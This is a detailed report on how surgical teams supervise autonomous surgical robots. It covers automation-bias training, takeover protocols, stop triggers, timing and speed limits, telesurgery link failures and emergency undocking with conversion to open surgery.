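No surgeon can do this calculation during an operation, and most of the numbers it requires don't exist. Even a well-measured failure rate would not be enough, because the probability of failure at this moment, with this patient's anatomy, may be very different from the average. The harms are no easier to estimate. A bile duct injury can affect a patient for life, whereas the surgeon feels the effects of an unneeded takeover immediately, in lost time and perhaps embarrassment. That could easily make surgeons wait too long to take over.

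A team can instead agree before the operation on visible conditions for pausing the robot. For clipping and cutting, these might be:

- The surgeon cannot name the structure between the jaws before they close.
- The instrument heads for a different place from the one the surgeon expected.
- An instrument tip leaves the picture, or the picture freezes.
- The robot needs a second correction on the same task.
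- Anyone in the room says "stop".

Nobody appears to have tested this list. Its advantage is that the surgeon decides when to pause in advance, with time to think, and then only has to recognise a condition during the operation. A hospital should set stricter conditions for cutting than for moving the camera, since a bad camera view is easy to reverse. Staff will probably start ignoring a rule that causes constant pauses, so the team should record how often each rule triggers and what they found each time.

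Experience alone may not produce good timing. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising a robot as it moved through an area with obstacles, novices intervened early, while intermediates and experts waited until the robot ran into difficulty. Experts were then better at steering it away from the place where it had failed. Waiting is reasonable when a robot can back out of a dead end, but a surgeon with the same habit may intervene only after the robot has made a harmful cut.

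Another approach is for the robot to request help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that leaving the decision to the supervisor is a heavy burden, because that person must monitor continuously and predict what the robot will do next. It proposes instead that the robot pass control to a human when its own estimates become uncertain, and studies this on a research version of the da Vinci handling soft tissue. This should catch some failures earlier, but a robot can also be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low. Surgeons who get used to these requests may stop looking for errors between them, much as the radiologists looked less at images the AI had not marked.

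### Which kinds of training help

No published trial appears to have tested whether training reduces automation bias in surgeons supervising an autonomous robot. The available evidence comes from process control, diagnosis and conventional keyhole surgery, and is mixed.

**Practice with wrong outputs** has been tested most directly. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment that trained 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation and analysed 23 of them. All were warned that the aid could fail, and half also experienced two failures in training, when the aid raised no alarm for a fault. In the later test, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the first fault without an alarm, against 18% of those who had practised. The warned group learned from that failure, and the gap narrowed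 to 22% against 18% on the second such fault, but in surgery the first failure would have happened to a patient.

At the end of the same experiment, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missing alarms had taught students to watch only for missing alarms. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses but not watch for missing alarms. A course for surgical robots should therefore include each kind of failure that surgeons need to catch, since a drill with a frozen picture probably won't teach them to notice the wrong tube.

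The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", in experts or novices. That seems right if "prevented" means eliminated, but the 80% and 18% figures suggest that training can greatly reduce a particular error, at least in a small group of students tested soon afterwards.

Feedback probably matters too, because people who accept a wrong answer don't usually know they have done so. In a study described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, surgeons rated AI answers to complex heart-surgery cases, then saw an expert's answer and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. An instructor could give similar feedback after each simulated run by replaying the moment when the wrong tube became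 recognisable.

**Stating the expected next move aloud** makes the surgeon commit to a prediction before the robot acts: "It should go to the left of the artery and put the second clip above the first." If the instrument goes elsewhere, the mismatch is obvious to the surgeon and to the bedside team, who also heard the prediction. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they must decide before seeing it.

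The nearest surgical test involved no robot or AI. In *Video-based training of situation awareness enhances minimally invasive surgical performance*, Kowalewski, Seifert and colleagues (2023) showed medical students videos of keyhole gallbladder surgery. For one group, the video stopped without warning and the students had to identify the duct, artery or connective tissue, or predict whether the gallbladder would tear. The other group watched the same videos without questions. Both groups then removed a gallbladder from a pig's liver in a training box, and the researchers analysed results for 61 students. The questioned group scored higher for technical skill (67.0 against 59.1) and lower for errors (3.5 against 4.7). Major clip misplacements occurred in 12% of the questioned group and 33% of the other group. Major injuries to the duct or artery occurred in 18% and 44% respectively, but the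 overall difference in such injuries was not statistically significant.

This is encouraging, since the questions resembled those a supervising surgeon must ask. But the students were novices using their own hands, and the trial didn't measure whether they would catch someone else's mistake. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how much they had learned, so a hospital should not judge such a course by asking participants whether it helped.

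**Cross-checking the anatomy** means confirming the target from evidence the robot did not supply. Gallbladder surgeons already use a standard check called the critical view of safety. Before anyone clips or cuts, the surgeon clears the tissue around the duct and artery, frees the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that only two structures enter the gallbladder. A supervising surgeon could require this view before allowing the robot to start. The surgeon would then be checking the anatomy directly instead of relying on the robot's explanation, which may only make a wrong choice more convincing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people accept its recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right.

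But people skip checks that take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so required extra work. Surgeons with a busy operating list are more likely to keep doing a short check before each irreversible step than a long one before every movement. They should also say what they see, because the students in the life-support experiment performed the checks without taking in the result.

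**Teaching the robot's known weaknesses** should help surgeons know where to look hardest. For the *SRT-H* robot, these would include cases where the duct and artery cross, which its training left out. This is more useful than a general warning that the robot may fail, which did little for the students who received only that. In slides published by the National Academies, 12 of 15 studies of making automation easier to understand found that it lessened the consequences of failures. This evidence is favourable, but many of these methods display information during the task rather than teaching it beforehand.

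*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and a chatbot's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, but it suggests that AI training had left room for improvement and that a warning about the specific case can help.

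Of the four methods, practice with wrong outputs seems the best place to start, and each run would include spoken predictions and the anatomy check. Trainers can then use the lessons on the robot's weaknesses to choose which wrong outputs to include.

### Avoiding too much distrust

A course that shows only failures could teach surgeons to stop the robot even when it is working correctly. If instructors counted only the errors caught, the results would still look excellent. For example, surgeons might reject 75% of wrong suggestions after training, up from 39%, but also reject 58% of correct ones, up from 23%. As the earlier table shows, they would be no better at telling the two apart.

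Excessive distrust can lead surgeons to take over unnecessarily. Each such takeover lengthens the operation and adds a change of control, and a surgeon who keeps interrupting loses whatever benefit the robot offers. Correct AI advice can be very valuable. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, it greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed without AI.

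For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test should measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. In a simulator, that means including many runs in which the robot does nothing wrong, some with unusual-looking but safe movements, and not telling trainees which runs contain a failure. Instructors cannot reproduce a failure rate of one clip in 500, because trainees would rarely see an error. But they can tell trainees afterwards that the simulator failed far more often than the real robot should, and repeat the test weeks later with a single failure late in a long, uneventful run.

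## Taking control back from the robot

Once a surgeon decides the robot is wrong, they still have to take control without hurting the patient. Stopping the arms leaves the instruments where they were, perhaps with a clip half closed around a duct, while the surgeon's hand controls are in a different position. The surgeon then has to finish or undo a movement the robot began, with a team that may not yet know anything has happened.

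### A takeover in eight steps

No manufacturer or surgical society appears to have published a takeover protocol for robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves. The protocol in this table is a proposal, and the last column gives the origin of each step. The device procedures all come from da Vinci robots, which are level 0.

| Step | Who acts | What they say | How it goes wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
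| 1. Stop the motion | Console surgeon, or whoever sees the danger first | "Stop." | The surgeon holds their hands still, as on a level 0 robot, and the robot carries on | Device procedure (emergency stop); proposal (separate pause) |
| 2. Announce it | Console surgeon | "Robot stopped. I'm taking over. Hands off the arms." | The assistant hears nothing and starts changing an instrument | Proposal |
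| 3. Confirm the safe state | Assistant, looking at the arms themselves | "All arms still. Current off." | Someone relies on a screen that has frozen | Proposal |
| 4. Check instruments and tissue | Console surgeon and assistant | "Left is holding the gallbladder. Right is half closed on the duct." | They check only the instrument that went wrong | Proposal |
| 5. Align the hand controls | Console surgeon | "Matching right." | The surgeon's fingers are closed while the jaws are open, and the jaws snap shut | Device procedure |
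| 6. Take control | Console surgeon, with the assistant confirming | "I have control." "You have control." | The robot's task is still active, and it resumes | Research prototype; wording from aviation |
| 7. Test a small movement | Console surgeon, with the assistant watching | "Moving right, away from the duct." | The wrong arm moves, or the surgeon tests towards the tissue | Proposal |
| 8. Decide whether to continue | Console surgeon, after asking the assistant and anaesthetist | "Finishing by hand", or "Converting." | The surgeon restarts the robot to save time | Device procedure; proposal (no restart) |

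Surgeons need to practice stopping an autonomous robot because they are used to instruments that stop when their hands do, as on a da Vinci. A robot that is working by itself needs a command to stop. Ideally it would accept both a pause, which ends the task but leaves the arms ready for the surgeon, and an emergency stop in case the pause fails. On the da Vinci Si, the emergency stop cuts off robotic control of every instrument and the camera, and the surgeon can't move any of them until someone clears the fault by pressing "Recover". That delay matters if an artery is bleeding. The assistant should also have a stop button within reach, since the console surgeon may be looking at a frozen picture.

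Taking over requires aligning the hand controls with the instruments. While the robot works, its instruments move away from where the surgeon last left them, so they no longer match the hand controls in position, angle or how far the jaws are open. If the robot scales hand movements down three to one and the hand controls are 30 mm out of place, the instrument tip would jump 10 mm if the robot closed that gap as soon as the surgeon took over.

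Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues, in *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, cite earlier work that compensates for this offset to make the switch fast and stable. Their own prototype, on a research robot at the German Aerospace Center, keeps the hand control coupled to the instrument while the robot works. Software pulls the instrument along a planned path with a small virtual force, and the surgeon can slow it down or speed it up by pushing on the hand control. When the surgeon takes over, the software sets the forward force to zero. The surgeon has to acknowledge every change of autonomy level, in either direction. This should prevent accidental changes, but in an emergency the acknowledgement should come after the robot has stopped, so that the surgeon doesn't have to give it while the tool is moving.

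Surgeons must be particularly careful when taking back control of an instrument with jaws. For the clip applier on Intuitive's single-port robot, the manual *da Vinci SP Instruments and Accessories* requires the surgeon to open the hand control to at least 90%, then open it further or roll it slightly, before the instrument will follow the hand. This is a sensible guard against closing a clip by accident when the surgeon is starting a new one. But if a robot has left the applier half closed on a duct, opening the hand control might open the jaws and drop the clip. A hospital should find out what its robot does in this case before teaching the step.

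The surgeon should test one instrument at a time, moving it a few millimetres. If the tip goes somewhere unexpected, the surgeon can't trust manual control either, and the team should go straight to removing the robot.

A safety notice from Intuitive Surgical about an arm fault gives the options for the final decision on a level 0 robot. If the fault does not clear, the team disables the arm, then continues with the other three, abandons the operation or converts. With an autonomous robot, the surgeon may also be tempted to let it resume. Its behaviour seldom reveals the cause of the malfunction, so a cautious rule would be to not let the robot attempt that task again in the same operation. The surgeon should also say where the instrument is going next before moving it.

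### When holding still does harm

A stopped arm usually holds its position, which is safe if the instrument is in open space but less safe if it is in the middle of a task.

A clamp half closed on an artery may be damaging the wall without stopping the flow. On the da Vinci Si, closed jaws stay closed after an emergency stop but may grip less firmly, so a vessel that was clamped to control bleeding could start to bleed again. If the arm stops with a needle halfway through tissue, each breath the patient takes drags the tissue against the needle. An arm that was pulling the gallbladder upwards keeps pulling. The tip of an electrosurgical instrument stays hot for a while after the current goes off and can burn whatever it rests on.

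Whether the robot should finish closing the clamp or pulling the needle through before it stops depends on why it is stopping. It should usually close a half-closed clip on the correct duct, but it should open one on the main bile duct, and it will choose wrongly if it has confused the two ducts. Holding still is therefore a reasonable default when the surgeon is there to decide, provided the robot keeps its grip and switches off the current.

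The team then needs to know, for each task, what the arms will do when they stop and who deals with the consequences. The anaesthetist may be able to hold the patient's breathing for a few seconds while the surgeon frees a needle. If an instrument will not open, the assistant has to release it by hand, but should first ask the surgeon what the jaws are holding, because opening them on a cut artery would restart the bleeding. Under Intuitive's instructions for the X and Xi, the assistant presses the emergency stop, inserts a release tool into a hole on top of the instrument and gives it about a quarter turn to open the jaws. The assistant then frees the tissue and withdraws the instrument, which should not be used again.

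### Who or what triggers the stop

The surgeon may interrupt the robot, the robot may request help, or a separate monitor may stop it. They catch different failures.

The surgeon's interruption is the only one of these likely to catch a mistake the robot makes with high confidence, such as smoothly approaching the wrong tube. But it is the slowest, and it depends on the surgeon's attention, which fades. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, add that when a surgeon interrupts, the robot must give up control safely and with as little delay as possible.

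A robot that requests help can warn the surgeon early and stop at a convenient point, such as before it picks up the needle. Nagy and Haidegger want the request to come as soon as the robot recognises a problem. However, the robot won't ask for help with an error it has not detected. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that most earlier research on such requests used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors, whereas its own study had real people step in.

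A monitor is software or hardware that checks the robot against fixed limits, such as force, speed or a boundary around a vessel. It can react in milliseconds, so it is the only real protection against a sudden jump. Such a limit stopped the arm in Yee and colleagues' fourth rabbit. But a monitor catches only what its designers thought to measure, and it can itself fail, as in the arm fault in Intuitive Surgical's notice. The robot compares readings from a primary and a secondary position sensor in each joint, and the arms stopped because a batch of the secondary sensors had failed early.

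A robot should stop when it requests that the surgeon take over, when a monitor stops it, or when the surgeon interrupts it. Only the surgeon should be able to restart it. The da Vinci Si's emergency stop already works roughly this way, since a person has to press "Recover". Courses should include all three kinds of stop, because after a request or a monitor's stop the surgeon has to work out what is wrong, whereas a surgeon who interrupted the robot already suspects a problem but may have acted late.

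### A time budget

If a tool is moving at 5 mm per second towards a vessel 10 mm away when the mistake becomes visible, the surgeon has 10 ÷ 5 = 2 seconds to stop it. The times in this table are illustrative and assume the tool moves at full speed until it stops.

| Stage | Unprepared surgeon | Prepared surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the tool is off course | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
| Decide to stop it | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
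| Press the pedal | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Robot comes to rest | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 2.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Distance the tool travels | 10.5 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Gap left before the vessel | None | 3.5 mm |

Half of the improvement comes from deciding faster, which is plausible if the team has agreed beforehand on conditions for stopping. Much less comes from faster hands or feet. In *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014) tested their hypothesis that hands react faster than feet by timing 47 medical professionals as they released hand and foot switches while looking through a microscope. Tests like this can help a designer choose between a button and a pedal. But the participants were waiting for a signal and knew what to do when it came, so their reaction times would cover only the last part of a surgeon's response.

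Training cannot lengthen the two seconds the surgeon has to respond. If the mistake becomes visible only 5 mm from the vessel, the surgeon has 1 second, and even the prepared surgeon is 0.3 seconds too late. Response times also vary after training. If the prepared surgeon's times averaged 1.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and followed a lognormal curve (one with a long tail of slow responses), about 6% of attempts would take longer than 2 seconds.

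Slowing the robot down is more dependable. To stop a tool at least *m* millimetres short of a vessel that is *d* millimetres away, when the whole response takes *T* seconds, its speed *v* must satisfy

*v* ≤ (*d* − *m*) / *T*.

For a margin of 2 mm, the tool could move at up to 6.2 mm per second with the prepared surgeon's response time of 1.3 seconds, and up to 3.8 mm per second with the unprepared surgeon's 2.1 seconds. Allowing for a slow response of 3 seconds would limit the tool to 2.7 mm per second. Applying that limit throughout would lengthen every operation, but it is needed only near structures that the robot must not damage.

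### Takeover experiments in surgery

Researchers have measured very little about how surgeons take back control from a robot. Nagy and Haidegger call time the most crucial factor in a handover of control, but found that studies of robots automating parts of operations rarely assess handovers. For their review, Colan and colleagues read 96 papers on autonomous surgical assistants in full and excluded 41 because they reported nothing on human factors. The studies they kept mostly measured workload, task time and ease of use. Hagmann and colleagues had their prototype perform peg transfer (moving small objects between pegs, a standard training exercise) and suturing to establish technical feasibility, not to time surgeons in an emergency.

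In the fourth rabbit, control did return to a surgeon, but the arm had not yet moved, so there was no half-finished action to take over. No published experiment appears to have measured how long surgeons take to regain control from a robot that has begun to make a mistake in soft tissue, or how well they operate in the next minute. The available numbers come from studies of driving.

### Takeover times in automated driving

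In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the interval between an alarm, or the start of a hazard, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Across 520 results, most of them averages for a group of drivers in one condition, the mean was 2.72 seconds and the range was 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest time came from drivers who had been given a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones.

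Comparisons within the same studies are better evidence of what causes the differences:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only alarm | 1.41 s faster |
| Alarm instead of no alarm | 0.58 s faster |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |

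The figure for sound and vibration is based on five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time probably took longer because they used it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. So 2.72 seconds is the average time people took, often when they could wait, rather than the fastest they could respond.

It is also an average of averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have been much slower, and that the unusually slow ones are those who crash. They also noted that the analysis covered the time taken and not the quality of the takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research finding that takeover speed alone does not determine safety, because a driver's mental load and understanding of the situation also affect what they do next.

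For a driving study, *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) fixed pieces of a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci surgeon's console and used its viewer as the windscreen. Fifteen licensed drivers, mostly young adults, each completed four scenarios. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the driver, head outside the viewer, typed a text message. An alarm sounded and the car gave up control 3 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in half of the scenarios, and the alarm was false in the rest.

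Takeovers took 2.82 seconds on average when the driver hit something and 2.70 when they didn't, an insignificant difference. In both groups, the average driver used about nine-tenths of the available time before first touching the brake or turning the wheel. Most of the collisions were with the kerb, which means many drivers reacted but then steered badly.

Practice did not make the drivers faster. Their situation awareness, which the researchers scored by asking about the surroundings after each scenario, rose slightly from one scenario to the next, and they had fewer collisions in the last two. Drivers with better awareness crashed less in those two scenarios, but over all four the relationship was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The study had 15 people and ran the scenarios in a fixed order, so learning is hard to separate from differences in difficulty.

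In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues found a slight fall in takeover times in a preliminary version with seven people and eight scenarios, but the larger study did not confirm it. Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers take over one second faster the second time deserves more weight because it draws on many more drivers. Much of that gain may come from no longer being surprised. If so, one or two drills would give surgeons most of the gain, and further drills should concentrate on understanding what has happened.

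### What carries over to surgery

Occupied hands almost certainly slow takeover in surgery too. A surgeon who has let go of the hand controls, or has looked up from the viewer to talk to a nurse, will need extra time to return. A team could require the surgeon to keep their head in the viewer and hands on the controls whenever the robot is near a structure it could injure. An alarm with sound probably also works better than a visual-only one in surgery, especially as the console surgeon's eyes are already busy. It would have to sound different from the anaesthetic machine's alarms.

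The times themselves transfer less well to surgery. A supervising surgeon should react faster than a driver typing a message, because the surgeon is supposed to be watching. Using a statistical model, Zhang and colleagues estimated 1.62 seconds for cars whose drivers must keep monitoring, against 2.15 seconds for more highly automated cars in otherwise similar urgent conditions. But only 34 of the 520 results came from conditions without an alarm, and a robot heading for the wrong tube gives no alarm. A surgeon also has more to do afterwards, including checking the tissue and matching the hand controls to the instruments. A driver's first touch on the brake usually makes the car safer, and the steering wheel is already aligned with the road wheels.

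For these reasons, a surgical test should record at least the time from the first visible sign of error to the robot stopping, and the time from then to the surgeon's first safe movement. It should also record what happened to the tissue, because a takeover is not good if the surgeon stops the robot in 1 second and then tears the duct.

### When the link fails in telesurgery

In telesurgery, the surgeon meant to take over may have lost contact with the robot. This will matter more as the practice spreads. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, reported in September that device companies are preparing for operations by surgeons often hundreds of miles away. Even a working link leaves the surgeon less time to respond. A delay of 0.1 seconds in each direction adds 0.2 seconds to the surgeon's response, during which a tool moving at 5 mm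 per second travels another millimetre.

The usual plan is to hand control to a surgeon in the room with the patient. During one operation in China over a public 5G network, two surgeons in Beijing and one in Liaoyang passed control between them as needed, and the team planned to switch immediately to bedside surgery if the network became unreliable. The operation succeeded without complications, which is good evidence that surgeons can transfer control over a working link. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the link fails and the remote surgeon cannot explain what they were doing.

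A few changes would adapt the protocol to a lost link. The local surgeon should decide when the link has failed, using a limit both surgeons agreed on before the operation, such as a picture frozen for 2 seconds. The local surgeon stops the robot and announces the takeover. Someone then locks out the remote console so delayed commands can't move an instrument when the link returns. A separate telephone line lets the remote surgeon describe the last step. During the operation, the remote surgeon should also name each step aloud so the local surgeon can continue if the phone fails too.

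In remote surgery, the local surgeon has to be in the room and able to finish the operation. A patient bleeding from an artery at 100 ml a minute would lose half a litre of blood during a five-minute wait for a surgeon from another ward. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026), an international consensus, devotes eight recommendations to emergency management and concludes that remote surgery can be safe and effective if hospitals put the safeguards in place.

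*Activity-Aware Recovery from Network Communication Loss in Teleoperated Robotic Surgery* (Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) instead proposes that the robot finish the subtask itself. When commands stop arriving, a neural network predicts what the surgeon would have done next, and the robot does that for up to 2 seconds. If the link is still down, the robot completes the current subtask using movement patterns learned from human demonstrations. It then enters an emergency stop and waits for the surgeon to reset it.

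The tests used recordings of peg transfer from 48 trials on a da Vinci and 15 on the research robot RAVEN. When half of the commands were lost, the instrument strayed by as much as nearly 26 mm without correction, but by less than 4.5 mm when the neural network filled in for the missing commands. After a complete loss of the link, the full system deviated from the human's recorded path by an average of about 1 to 4 mm, depending on the movement.

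The proposal has some merit because stopping halfway can do harm, but moving objects between pegs is an easier problem than surgery. The transfer has a clear end, with the object resting on a peg and the instruments in view, and nothing bleeds or changes shape during it. In surgery, a deviation of 4 mm could put a clip in the wrong place on a duct only a few millimetres wide. The average durations of the movements add up to about 22 seconds per transfer, so if the link failed at the start, the remote surgeon would be unable to see or stop the robot for that long. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh acknowledge that they have not tested the system on soft tissue or with surgeons using it live.

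For gaps of a fraction of a second, filling in the surgeon's movement may well be safer than stopping and starting. For longer failures, the case for letting the robot finish the subtask is strongest where nobody nearby can operate, as on a battlefield or in space. In a hospital with a local surgeon ready, a robot that kept acting would complicate the takeover, because the surgeon would have to stop it first. If a hospital did allow this, the robot should take only short actions that reduce harm, such as easing the pull on an organ, and should never start a new cut. The bedside team would need to know in advance which movements to expect and be able to stop them.

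## Removing the robot and finishing the operation by hand

If the surgeon cannot regain control, or the patient is bleeding or in cardiac arrest and cannot wait, the team has to take the robot off the patient and carry on without it. The published procedures are all for level 0 robots, mostly the da Vinci, but most of the physical work would be the same with a robot that had been operating by itself.

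Staff rarely have to remove the robot and finish a real operation by hand. Figures in *Emergency conversions in robotic thoracic surgery* (Donaldson and Reisenauer, 2026) imply that about 1% of robotic operations to remove a lobe of the lung ended in an emergency switch to open surgery. Many surgeons also know of no plan to follow. Of the 50 urologists surveyed in *The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery* (Wang, Khanmammadova and colleagues, 2026), 40 knew of no protocol at their hospital for a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery.

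*Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) gives the fullest guidance. Fifty-two people who work with surgical robots proposed steps, then voted on them over three rounds, and 37 statements reached at least 80% agreement. The panel did not vote on the order of the steps, which the researchers chose, and nobody has yet tested the guidance in a drill or an operation.

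### From the call to the first incision

A fixed phrase should signal the team to start removing the robot. *When seconds matter* describes a protocol that uses "Emergency undock". Only the console surgeon may say it for a surgical emergency, and only the anaesthetist for a breathing or heart problem. Ryan's panel wanted the surgeon to also say whether to remove all the arms or only some, and the team to repeat aloud which arm nobody may touch.

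Restricting who can order the robot's removal makes it less likely that someone will pull out an instrument that is holding an artery shut. But the console surgeon may be unable to see the danger, so the team should agree before the operation on someone at the operating table who can also give the order.

The panel agreed unanimously that if a robotic instrument is controlling bleeding, the team should not undock its arm until a keyhole instrument or direct pressure through an open incision has taken over. Support was weakest, at 83%, for telling the console surgeon to stop operating as soon as the team decides to undock, even if the bleeding continues. Presumably the surgeon would stop the repair but keep hold of the vessel.

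The surgeon then opens the jaws of the other instruments and straightens them, and the assistant checks on the screen that they are empty before pulling them out. If the jaws do not respond, the assistant uses the manual release tool. Intuitive lists a separate release kit for one of its staplers, so a hospital that uses that stapler needs both.

The team removes the instruments before detaching the arms from the trocars. *Standardising robotic system setup* (Shakir, Lingam and colleagues, 2025), an expert consensus on the da Vinci Xi, reports that its panel rejected a rule that arms must come off one at a time, because several people can work faster. According to the panel, one person can also withdraw two instruments at once.

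Staff cannot drive the Xi's cart away while any arm is attached to a trocar, even if that trocar is already out of the patient. If the power fails, they open a panel at the front of the base, turn a red lever and push the cart by hand. It weighs 840 kg, so this takes two people. Directions for moving the cart such as "towards the feet" are safer than "left", which depends on where the listener is standing.

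Open surgery can begin before the console surgeon arrives. Ryan's panel agreed that a trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding, and that the surgeon may use a quick antiseptic instead of a full scrub. In six drills described in *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (Bludevich, Dickson and colleagues, 2024), the surgeon took 90 to 193 seconds, with an average of 132, to reach the bedside after deciding to convert. In 132 seconds, a patient with an uncontrolled vessel bleeding at 500 ml a minute would lose more than a litre of blood. After a bleeding drill described in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019), most of the senior surgeons said they would have told the assistant to start the incision sooner if the assistant had been a resident.

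### How the emergency changes the order

The first two columns of this table draw mainly on the guidance from Ryan, Shakir and their colleagues. The third is a proposal.

| Role | Major bleeding | Cardiac arrest | Unresponsive robot gripping tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console surgeon | Presses on the vessel, names the arm to leave, then scrubs | Opens the jaws, orders all instruments out, goes to the table | Stops the robot, says what the jaws are holding, goes to the table |
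| Bedside assistant | Takes over the pressure, starts the incision if trained | Removes instruments and arms, then starts chest compressions | Opens the jaws with the release tool while watching the tissue |
| Scrub nurse | Prepares the open instruments and the surgeon's gown | Removes the instruments and arms on the nearer side | Hands over the release tool, prepares keyhole instruments |
| Circulating nurse | Calls for help, turns on the lights, moves the cart last | Calls for help, turns on the lights, moves the cart as soon as it is free | Notes the error code, moves the cart, by hand if necessary |
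| Anaesthetist | Gives fluid and blood, reports the patient's condition | Leads the resuscitation | Pauses the patient's breathing briefly if it is dragging on the tissue |

Nurses should check these assignments before a hospital adopts them. Ryan's panel assigned tasks to scrub and circulating nurses but had no nurses on it, and only two of its 52 members were anaesthetists.

If the robot can control the vessel during major bleeding, the team removes it late in the conversion. Shehata, Watkins and Servais (2025) describe their hospital's procedure for chest surgery in *Emergency Conversion Preparedness Is Paramount in Robotic Thoracic Surgery*. The surgeon presses on the vessel with a robotic instrument while the assistant makes a small incision and pushes in a sponge on a stick. The camera stays in so that everyone can see the sponge replace the instrument. The surgeon then leaves the console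 and scrubs, the team removes the robot, and the surgeons enlarge the incision. If the assistant cannot place the sponge, the surgeon leaves one robotic arm pressing on the vessel and opens the chest.

Experts are divided on when to take over pressure from the robotic arm. In *Recommendations for Emergency Robotic Thoracic Conversions and Intraoperative Resuscitation*, Reddington, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) polled 21 chest surgeons. Donaldson and Reisenauer report that 71% supported leaving the arm pressing until the chest was open, while 67% accepted having the assistant take over the pressure first, just short of the 70% needed for consensus. Donaldson and Reisenauer consider both methods reasonable, depending on how well the robot is holding and how capable the assistant is.

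Both methods rely on the arm holding still, which is a poor assumption if the robot is compromised. An arm that has just moved by itself might move again while the surgeon is scrubbing. With a compromised robot, the assistant should get a sponge or keyhole clamp onto the vessel as early as possible, and the surgeon should not leave the arm holding the vessel unattended. If the robot cannot control the bleeding at all, the team immediately removes the instruments and opens the patient.

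In cardiac arrest, the team has to remove the robot at once so that someone can compress the chest. Between 80% and 90% of Wang's urologists chose each of four steps for an arrest during pelvic surgery: letting the gas out of the abdomen, removing the instruments, undocking the robot and levelling the table. Letting the gas out matters because its pressure can slow the return of blood to the heart. The five-item flowchart that Hübler, Hensel and colleagues used in their arrest drills (*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, 2026) omits this step, so a hospital borrowing the flowchart should add it.

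In five of Hübler's 18 drills, staff began chest compressions after the instruments were out but while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues advise waiting until the robot is fully detached, because a team can confirm this more easily than it can confirm that no instrument is still inside. Waiting does little harm if undocking takes well under a minute, as it did in their drills. If an arm were stuck, though, waiting to detach it could harm the patient more than starting compressions once someone had counted every instrument out.

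An unresponsive robot gripping tissue is usually less urgent, but rushing can turn it into a bleeding emergency. If the jaws are holding a cut artery, the assistant needs a clamp in place before releasing them. If the release tool doesn't open the jaws, the surgeon has to reach the tissue by keyhole or open surgery with the instrument still in place. The cart can't move until someone has at least detached that arm.

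### Differences between robots

The da Vinci Xi carries all its arms on one cart, so the whole robot has to stay at the table while one arm is controlling bleeding. Other robots, such as Medtronic's Hugo, have a separate cart for each arm, so the team can leave that arm in place and wheel the others away. Ryan and colleagues judged that 12 of their 37 consensus statements depend on the robot's design, and they advise following the manufacturer's procedure where it conflicts with the consensus.

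Hübler's teams took an average of 41 seconds to undock the Hugo and 21 seconds to undock the da Vinci, but they started chest compressions after about the same time with both robots. On the Hugo, the scrub nurse removed three of the four arms, which freed the assistant earlier. In six of the nine Hugo drills, the robot sounded loud alarms when its contact strips touched something during undocking. Teams should practise with that noise because it could drown out an instruction.

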